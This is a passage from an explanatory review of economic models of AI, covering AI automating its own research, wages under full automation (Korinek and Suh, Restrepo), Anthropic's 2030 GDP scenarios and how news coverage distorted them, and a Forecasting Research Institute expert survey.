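Chan and colleagues nevertheless think an explosion is possible. Using estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. Davidson and Korinek are among the 22 authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their model.

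### How much AI adds to AI research now

The loop in Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts when AI can do all software research. Today's systems do part of it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, written at METR, compare them to a robot picking apples from the lower branches of a tree. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is:

reach × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − reach) × e^(−human effort)

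"Reach" is the share of improvements that AI agents can find. Each kind of effort is weighted by how productive it is. Suppose people have found half of all the improvements and agents can find 60 percent of the rest. The agents quickly find everything within reach, and the undiscovered share falls from 50 to 20 percent. Running the agents again adds nothing, but people keep finding the same fraction of what remains each month as before.

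In this model, a new generation of AI gives research a one-time jump, whereas in the models above it causes a lasting acceleration. Self-improvement takes off only if each generation's discoveries extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous generation's did. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which no one knows. Davidson and colleagues' model instead counts shallow and deep improvements as the same kind of progress.

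The evidence up to March 2026 fits the apple picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, while two typical AI contributions saved about 1 percent each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that running an agent on such a problem is worth between a week and a month of professional work.

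AI has taken on much more of the work since then. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and for free, researchers moved to the remaining tasks, and computing power were no constraint, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.8 times (1 ÷ 0.74²). This is a rough upper limit, and the real figure is probably lower because AI's work isn't free and people still have to check it.

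The remaining tasks may be the harder ones. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find it harder to come up with research ideas than to carry them out. Two researchers thought that generating ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad was the bottleneck. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

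Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. In Anthropic's own economic model, covered in a later section, AI has only a small effect on research by 2030. Better data would narrow the disagreement, especially data from the companies' accounts on how much they spend on researchers, on computing power for experiments, and on computing power to run AI researchers.

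## Korinek, Suh and Restrepo: wages when machines can do all work

If AI automates research and then production, output could grow very quickly. But most people live on wages, which would depend on what employers will pay for human work once machines can do it too. Two papers assume human-level AI from the start and work out what happens to wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages collapse to the return on a machine. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages as a whole end up no lower than before AI, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

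The papers define AGI differently. Korinek and Suh mean AI that can perform every task people can perform. For Restrepo, an economist at Yale, AGI exists once people know how to do all economically valuable work with some finite amount of computing power, however large. His definition would be met even if using AI to do a nurse's job cost $1 million an hour, which no hospital would pay.

### Tasks in order of difficulty

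Korinek and Suh split work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, and walking over rough ground ranks much higher. At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

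Some tasks always remain for people if human tasks have no maximum complexity, but if the brain's limits set a maximum, machines eventually pass it and can then do every human task.

In the model, one unit of capital does the same work as one worker on any task machines can do. Production requires every kind of task, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do, but pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. As long as labour is scarce, extra capital raises wages, because machines and people do different tasks and production requires both.

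The table applies the paper's formula to its starting values, in which machines can do 61 percent of tasks and each worker has 4.6 units of capital. The starting wage is 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If the capital stock stays the same, further automation lowers wages immediately, but if the stock doubles, wages are still above their starting level when machines can do 80 percent of tasks.

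Eventually there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. No employer will pay them more than the machine costs, and competition for jobs pulls everyone else's wage down to the same level. With the starting level of capital, this happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks, so wages can collapse well before AI can do everything.

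### The scenarios

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do all tasks by year 20 | Growth speeds up to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do all tasks by year 5 | Growth speeds up sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

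In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, capital catches up, and around year 9 wages start to grow again.

The 5-year and 20-year figures come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, put the chance of each of the three scenarios in the table at more than 10 percent. A threshold that low doesn't show which one Korinek thought most likely.

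The 18 percent growth rate follows from assumed values. A unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.1 replaces worn-out capital and 0.04 compensates savers for waiting. Dividing the remaining 0.36 by 2, a measure of how strongly people prefer steady consumption, gives 0.18. If a unit of capital produced 0.3, growth would be 8 percent. Nobody has data on what capital would produce in an economy that needed no workers, so the predicted collapse in wages is more reliable than the growth rate.

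Automation can outpace capital accumulation even when complexity has no upper limit. With the same parameter values, wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that pace wage growth slows, and above 18 percent a year wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in US private business since 1950 has been 1.7 percent a year, so in this model wages would fall to the machine's level only if automation ran about ten times faster than in the past or people ran out of tasks.

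### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and doing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is a bottleneck.

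With enough computing power, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Suppose people alone ran the power stations while computers did everything else. As computing grew, the fixed supply of electricity would become more valuable, until it was worthwhile to use some computers to run power stations. People could still work there, but growth would no longer depend on them.

People may keep doing some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work never will be. This is less comforting than it sounds, because people would keep these jobs only while their wages were lower than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

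### Pay as the price of computing power

Suppose a machine needs a certain amount of computing to do an hour of Maria's work. An employer who hires Maria can rent that computing to someone else, so she is worth its market price. No employer will pay her more, because the machine would be cheaper. If she earns less, a rival can hire her, free the computing and make a profit, and this competition bids her pay up. Therefore:

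hourly pay = price of computing × computing a machine needs for an hour of her work

If Maria can do several kinds of work, she does best in the one that takes a machine the most computing.

Suppose that computing power of 10^15 calculations a second rents for $1 an hour. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 computer works out at about $0.57 an hour over three years, so $1 leaves something for electricity and buildings. Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power that run from 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second. If a machine needs as much as the brain and works at human speed, the formula gives these earnings for a 2,000-hour year:

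| Computing needed (calculations a second) | Yearly pay at $1 an hour | Yearly pay if the price halves four times |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $2,000 | $125 |
| 10^16 | $20,000 | $1,250 |
| 10^17 | $200,000 | $12,500 |
| 10^18 | $2 million | $125,000 |

Four halvings would take ten years at the recent rate. The formula is simple, but we can't use it to predict whether wages would leave workers destitute or wealthy until someone measures how much computing AI needs for each job. AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain does.

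In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power falls as computing power accumulates, then levels off at the value of what an extra unit could produce. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors' performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. If progress in AI chips slows similarly, human work will keep its value for longer.

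### What happens to the labour share

Once machines do all the bottleneck work, labour's share of income can't exceed human brainpower's share of all computing power. If the number of Trammell and Korinek's virtual researchers kept doubling every ten months from 10 million, it would reach 8 billion, matching the human population, in eight years. Labour's share could then be at most half, and eight years later the limit would be about 0.1 percent. Sixteen more years of doubling is a lot to assume, but with slower growth in computing the limit would still fall, only later.

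Pay can rise even as workers' share of output shrinks. In Restrepo's equations, if AI also does the science, pay rises in line with technology. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, computing growth of 10 percent a year would raise pay by about 3.2 percent a year and output by about 13.2 percent a year. Pay would grow faster than it has over the past 150 years, while workers' share of output still went to zero. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can recover after a collapse if AI improves technology.

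According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the US labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, yet further automation would still raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above about 3. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that wages are about to fall. If AI could replace people perfectly in every task, the elasticity would be far above both thresholds.

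### Why only one of the papers has wages falling

Restrepo proves that total wages can't end up lower than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they choose to work in the AI economy, they must earn at least as much there.

Restrepo's proof starts from an economy in which people are the only scarce input. Korinek and Suh start from something like the present, in which each worker has 4.6 units of capital, which accounts for much of the wage. In their model, full automation raises the yearly return on a unit of capital from about 0.16 to 0.50. Workers in a zone without AI would therefore pay about three times as much for their buildings and tools, and would earn no more than workers outside it. If Korinek and Suh had started from an economy in which machines could do nothing, the wage would have begun and ended at the same level,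 which is consistent with Restrepo's proof.

The two results are compatible, but a forecast for today's workers has to start from today's economy. Thompson and colleagues similarly doubt that moving from partial to full automation would benefit workers, and cite research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

Restrepo also expects losses during the transition. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers move gradually to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, pay can drop suddenly when a breakthrough arrives. A group of workers is hit hardest when AI learns to do the last task that only they could do.

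### Demand for human service

Customers may want a person to do some jobs even when a machine could do them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, if people kept just 10 percent of tasks forever, wages would stay near the machine's level until capital per worker had roughly doubled. Wages would eventually reach nearly ten times their starting level, and labour would still earn about half of all income.

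Some evidence suggests that they would refuse. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Alex Imas found people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good when they learned that others couldn't buy it, and that AI involvement sharply reduced this premium. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending and jobs to move to a "relational sector", where the person providing the service is part of its value. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that craft fairs stay popular although similar goods are usually cheaper on Amazon. But the experiments measure a taste for exclusive goods, which is weak evidence about nursing or teaching, and craft fairs employ few people.

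Restrepo replies that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport, where Thompson and colleagues argue that spectators pay to see human struggle. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects legal barriers and distrust of machines to fade, but demand for human athletes, clergy and companionship to last longer. Wages would grow with the economy if people spent a steady share of their growing income on such services, but whether they would is unsettled.

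### Land and energy

Scarce resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that a resource in fixed supply receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and by year 25 they have fallen to the return on capital. This happens because the fixed resource slows the build-up of capital, which then can't keep pace with automation.

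Restrepo accepts that the proof breaks down here, since a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI would also expand the supply of both, and that total income from everything except computing would still rise. That helps workers who own land, but someone who spends 40 percent of a fixed wage on rent and energy could afford about 29 percent less of everything if those prices doubled.

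### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh model a single household that owns all the capital, so it gets much richer while its wage collapses. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. Korinek proposes giving a "small sliver" of the growing output to workers whose labour has lost value. By the model's numbers, restoring the old wage would take about a third of output when the wage collapsed, and about 4 percent once output had grown tenfold. The transfer would be hardest to afford at the start, when governments would have had the least time to prepare. Taxing capital to pay for it would also slow the growth that makes it affordable.

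In the Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI*, Korinek (2026) suggests universal basic income or universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Thompson and colleagues worry that great wealth could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. Pay might then no longer match the value of what workers produce, and people could need transfers to maintain their standard of living.

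Governments could also slow automation down. In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh calculate that a government trying to maximise wage growth would let automation run freely until about year 14 and then hold it back, so that wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. A country that held back alone would fall far behind its rivals.

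## Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Suh worked out what happens to wages once machines can do every task. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, covers the years before that point, using a model of the US economy up to January 2030. In its three scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, US GDP in 2030 is respectively 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent above the no-AI path. Korinek and his coauthors write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios are meant to help people who disagree about AI's effects find out which inputs they disagree about.

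The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets visitors change the inputs and see the resulting economy. Anthropic gains if people believe AI will matter a great deal, and one of the model's starting values comes from data on how people use Claude, its own product. But the equations and inputs are public, so anyone can rerun the model with more cautious numbers. Outside economists commented on drafts, including Restrepo, Tonetti, Cunningham, Benjamin Jones and Acemoglu, whose own estimate is among the lowest, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

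### Reach, use and gain

In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of US workers. It doesn't affect the work of everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. This division is crude. Anthropic's tool suggests that displaced coders might become nurses, but the official job classification the paper uses puts registered nurses in the cognitive group.

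Three inputs determine how much AI raises productivity: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much productivity rises each time they do. Two more determine who benefits: how much of AI's work replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks for people appear for each task AI takes over.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
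|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain each time (natural log) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work that replaces workers | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A gain of 0.30 raises productivity on the task by 35 percent, since e^0.30 ≈ 1.35. A gain of 0.45 raises it by 57 percent, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles it.

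The 2026 values are based on some evidence, while the 2030 values are assumptions. The 14 percent comes from a measure of which work tasks people already do with Claude. The 10 percent is a rough estimate from a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms said they used AI in late 2025, though most of them used it for only a few tasks.

The formula for total factor productivity (TFP) is a close relative of Acemoglu's:

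TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share done with AI × gain

| Scenario | Affected × used × gain | Times labour share of 0.6 | TFP gain in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The full model gives a smaller gain in the extreme case because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, so spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula.

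The modest scenario's gain is almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, but it arrives in about six years instead of ten. The extreme scenario's product is 20 times as large as the modest one's, mostly because the inputs are multiplied together. No single input is more than three times as large. A forecaster who is confident that AI will become very capable has settled only one of the three inputs, the share of tasks AI can affect. If that share were half, as in the extreme scenario, but people used AI as little and gained as little from it as in the modest one, TFP would rise by only about 1.8 percent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.30).

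Even the extreme scenario falls short of human-level AI, because it excludes physical work. In that scenario, AI can affect about 80 percent of cognitive work, and people use it for 60 percent of that, so AI does a little under half of all cognitive work.

### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

GDP rises more than TFP because firms also buy more machines. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent above its no-AI path. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the extra machines add roughly 0.4 × 13.8 = 5.5 percent to GDP, on top of 3.1 percent from TFP. Higher unemployment lowers GDP by about half a percent, leaving a gain of about 8 percent. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent above its no-AI path, and the extra capital adds more to GDP than TFP does.

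Firms want this much capital partly because a more productive economy can make good use of it. Automation adds to the demand because when AI takes over a task, the employer pays for computing power instead of a wage. All the money that went to the worker then goes to the owners of capital, even if the employer saves very little by switching.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They say five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than this, but they expect much of the new capital to be computers, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from around the world. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, the same AI would raise GDP by 21 percent in the extreme scenario instead of 32. With unlimited capital, it would raise GDP by 43 percent.

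A capital stock 56 percent above its no-AI path in 2030 would mean about $66 trillion of extra capital, or about $19 trillion a year from mid-2026. The US economy now produces about $31 trillion a year. The estimate uses Korinek and colleagues' assumption that the capital stock is about 3.5 times GDP, and the dollar figures in Anthropic's tool, which imply a 2030 GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI. The model allows for money from abroad but doesn't include saving decisions, so it gives no evidence that anyone would lend on this scale. Unless computing becomes much cheaper than the model assumes, the extreme GDP figure is probably too high, even if AI is as capable and widely used as the scenario assumes.

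### Wages and jobs

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
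| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For comparison, US growth peaked at 4.7 percent during the dot-com boom, in 1999, and annual unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. The growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent is about 16.6 percent in the usual year-on-year terms.

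Growth this fast occurs during the transition, as AI takes over cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of that work rises from about 2 percent in mid-2026 to 48 percent in January 2030. Another rise of that size would bring it to about 94 percent, so the share can't keep rising at that pace for long. Growth could stay high for a while if the gain on each task kept rising, but the scenario gives no reason to expect 15 percent growth through the 2030s.

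Pay outside cognitive work rises because AI makes cognitive work cheap and plentiful, while workers such as electricians stay as scarce as before. If AI speeds up the design and approval of new buildings, for example, developers need more people to build them. In the model, workers therefore move from cognitive jobs to other jobs, but two things slow this down.

Cognitive wages fall slowly. Each year they move only halfway to the level at which employers would keep everyone, so employers lay people off in the meantime. Laid-off workers then struggle to change occupation. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search for a job in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as a search for another cognitive job. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that changing occupation gets harder when very many people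 try it at once. They had to choose these values by judgment because no economy has experienced AI displacement on this scale.

The speed at which wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would be 42 percent below its no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, cognitive pay would be 2.8 percent above its no-AI path and 24 percent would be unemployed. The headline figures, pay 11.5 percent below the no-AI path and 17.9 percent unemployment, fall between these cases because of an assumption about employers, so the extreme scenario's unemployment forecast is only as reliable as that assumption.

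The effect on the average wage also depends on capital. To a first approximation:

wage gain ≈ affected × used × gain − ⅔ × rise in the cost of capital

In the substantial scenario, the average wage would be about 5.5 percent higher if capital were unlimited. But demand for machines raises the cost of capital by 4.6 percent, which reduces the wage gain to about 2 percent. When capital is harder to get, as in the 21 percent case, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below its no-AI path, although GDP is much higher.

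In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn about what they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital receive nearly all the gain, and their income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would require transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Compensation could be much harder with weaker AI. In one variant, AI is only as productive as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers to the same degree as in the extreme one and capital is scarce. Protecting cognitive workers' income would then require 84 percent of the GDP gain.

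The official US labour share is 53 percent, already below the 56 percent in the substantial scenario. But the official series measures the share differently, so this doesn't show that the scenario has come true early. A fair test would compare the changes in the two measures since 2026.

### What US adults expect

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the project in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long someone displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation.

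Nearly a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. 52 percent expected AI to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, but 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job.

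The survey did not ask about GDP, so Korinek and colleagues put each respondent's answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Only 3,259 people gave usable answers to all five questions, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030. Anthropic's tool gives the typical respondent's gain as 10 percent, probably because it puts the median answer to each of the five questions into the model. That method gives about 10 percent, which need not match the median of the individual results.

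The 8 percent GDP gain is too fragile to report as what Americans expect. According to the survey's appendix, people in cognitive jobs gave a median answer of 27 percent when asked how much of their own working time would go on tasks AI could do by 2030. The list of eight tasks implied 71 percent, so people seem to expect AI to do much more of other people's work than of their own. With 27 percent and the other median answers unchanged, the model's approximate formulas give a GDP gain of about 4 percent, less than half as much.

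### What the model leaves out

For people outside cognitive work, the scenarios' most important omission is robots. Capable robots would raise GDP further, but they would also do the work of electricians and builders, whose pay rises by a third in the extreme scenario because they are scarce. Displaced cognitive workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and the effect on wages could start to resemble the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

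Feedback from research would also push growth up. In the model, the economy spends a set share of GDP on research, so a larger economy does more of it, but new ideas take decades to pay off. Even in the extreme scenario, the technology that comes from this research is only 0.6 percent better by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Discoveries never improve AI itself, so the model can't produce the explosive growth that Davidson, Korinek and colleagues found possible. This omission matters less because the extreme scenario already assumes very fast AI progress, which Anthropic says would probably require AI that can improve itself. Adding a self-improvement loop would count some of that progress twice. Several reviewers still thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

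In the model, AI doesn't make machines better at the tasks they already did before 2024. If AI also improved existing factories and software, GDP would rise by more. Labour would probably also keep a larger share of income, because people would spend relatively less on work that machines do cheaply.

Most of the other omissions make the scenarios look too favourable. In a real economy, laid-off workers spend less, which can lead other firms to lay people off as well. The model leaves out this spiral and financial crises, so it probably understates unemployment in the extreme scenario and overstates GDP. Leaving out the boom in building data centres has the opposite effect for now. Workers who change occupation in the model immediately earn the full wage of the new job, whereas in past episodes displaced workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. The results also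 assume that AI causes no catastrophes.

The scenarios leave out policy, which could move the results either way. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* mentions opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI, which would slow adoption. Retraining and income support could soften the losses. Governments seem more likely to intervene in the more extreme scenarios. With nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, politicians would be under great pressure to slow automation, so the omission probably makes the extreme scenario's GDP figure too high.

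Some reviewers thought the extreme case was more a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Korinek and colleagues say none of the three scenarios can be ruled out today. The paths barely differ until after 2027, but Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. Measuring these directly is a better test than waiting for GDP, which is too noisy to distinguish the modest scenario's 2.4 percent growth from the usual 2 percent.

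### How $44 trillion lost its conditions

In Anthropic's tool, US GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all in 2025 dollars.

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped direct work on the tool, gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to the text published in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), he told the audience that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI had started to drive scientific and technical progress faster than people can easily follow. Financial Express quotes him as saying that one internal model suggested a US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030 "if AI models diffuse into the economy in the coming year".

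That sentence's only condition is wide use, but the scenario requires more. AI must be able to affect 80 percent of cognitive work, more than double productivity wherever people use it, and work without a person 90 percent of the time. The timing also differs. In the paper's adoption curves, AI does only about 6 percent of the economy's tasks in October 2027, a year after the lecture, and reaches 30 percent in January 2030.

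Clark conceded that the figure sounded far-fetched but said it followed from "the technology continuing to get better". AI also gets better in the substantial scenario, where GDP is $8 trillion lower. Clark also said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. That may be true of the real world, but in the extreme scenario, where the model produces the $44 trillion figure, AI creates no new tasks for people and better technology from research adds almost nothing. Nearly all the extra output comes from doing existing work more cheaply and from the capital that firms add as they automate it.

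News reports then dropped or changed more of the conditions. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) described the model as "forecasting" the result. Report's version of the story, *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), kept "under certain conditions" without listing them, and said that AI could increase US output by almost 50 percent. The rise from today's $30.8 trillion to $44.4 trillion is 44 percent, but some of that would happen without AI, and the gain over an economy without AI is 32 percent.

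The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* said that an "Anthropic model forecasts" the figure and that output could "nearly double". BOL News repeated the doubling but left "could" out of its headline, "Anthropic: AI Fuels US Economic Boom to $44T by 2030". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* explained that the scenario is extreme, though its headline presented it as Clark's own expectation.

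Financial Express did much better, stating that the figure was not a prediction and setting out all three scenarios. But it wrote that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks in the extreme scenario, when the paper's figure is just under half. Anthropic makes this mistake easy by writing in its own tool that AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and "does nearly all of them autonomously". The quoted phrase refers to how AI does the work people give it, and in this scenario people still do about half of cognitive work without AI.

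By 26 October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) had moved the condition to the line below the headline and worded it as "singularity-like conditions". That phrase doesn't correspond to any of the model's inputs, so readers couldn't use it to check whether the conditions were being met.

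## The Forecasting Research Institute's survey: forecasts conditional on rapid progress

Anthropic gave no probabilities for its scenarios. Karger and colleagues asked people both how likely each level of AI is by the end of 2030 and what would happen to US growth, jobs and inequality if it arrived. Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects growth of only 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. That is about a tenth of what Davidson or Erdil and Besiroglu mean by explosive growth.

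### Who answered

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Its researchers worked with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Coefficient Giving, for which Davidson wrote in 2021, funded the survey.

The Institute invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. After checking their credentials, Karger and colleagues kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from think tanks, and called the last two groups "AI experts". They also recruited 38 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public $30 or $40 in total. Prizes went to the best explanations,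 since nobody can score the long-range forecasts before 2030.

Because 97 percent of the invited experts did not take part, the sample could easily differ from the profession. The economists who answered were younger, more European and less cited than those who didn't, and only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. The weighting changes some results. Without it, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress is 4.0 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

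Karger and colleagues dropped contradictory answers that experts left unchanged when given the chance to revise them, such as an overall growth forecast higher than the same person's forecasts for all three scenarios. Members of the public had no chance to revise, and about a quarter of their answers on growth to 2030 were dropped. Another check compared each overall forecast with the weighted sum of the same person's conditional forecasts. This check was extremely loose: as they define it, someone who forecast 2.5 percent overall would fail only if the weighted sum was above 15 percent or below −10 percent. The checks changed the medians little.

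### Three levels of AI

In the slow scenario, AI writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some modern homes.

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days and can draft novels that mainstream publishers would accept. Taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could drive, and robots do the dishes in any US home as fast as most people.

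In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer prize, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts, while other agents run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive would. Robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and people mostly set the overall direction.

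The rapid scenario comes close to human-level AI because it requires AI to also match people on cost and reliability. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matches what has happened.

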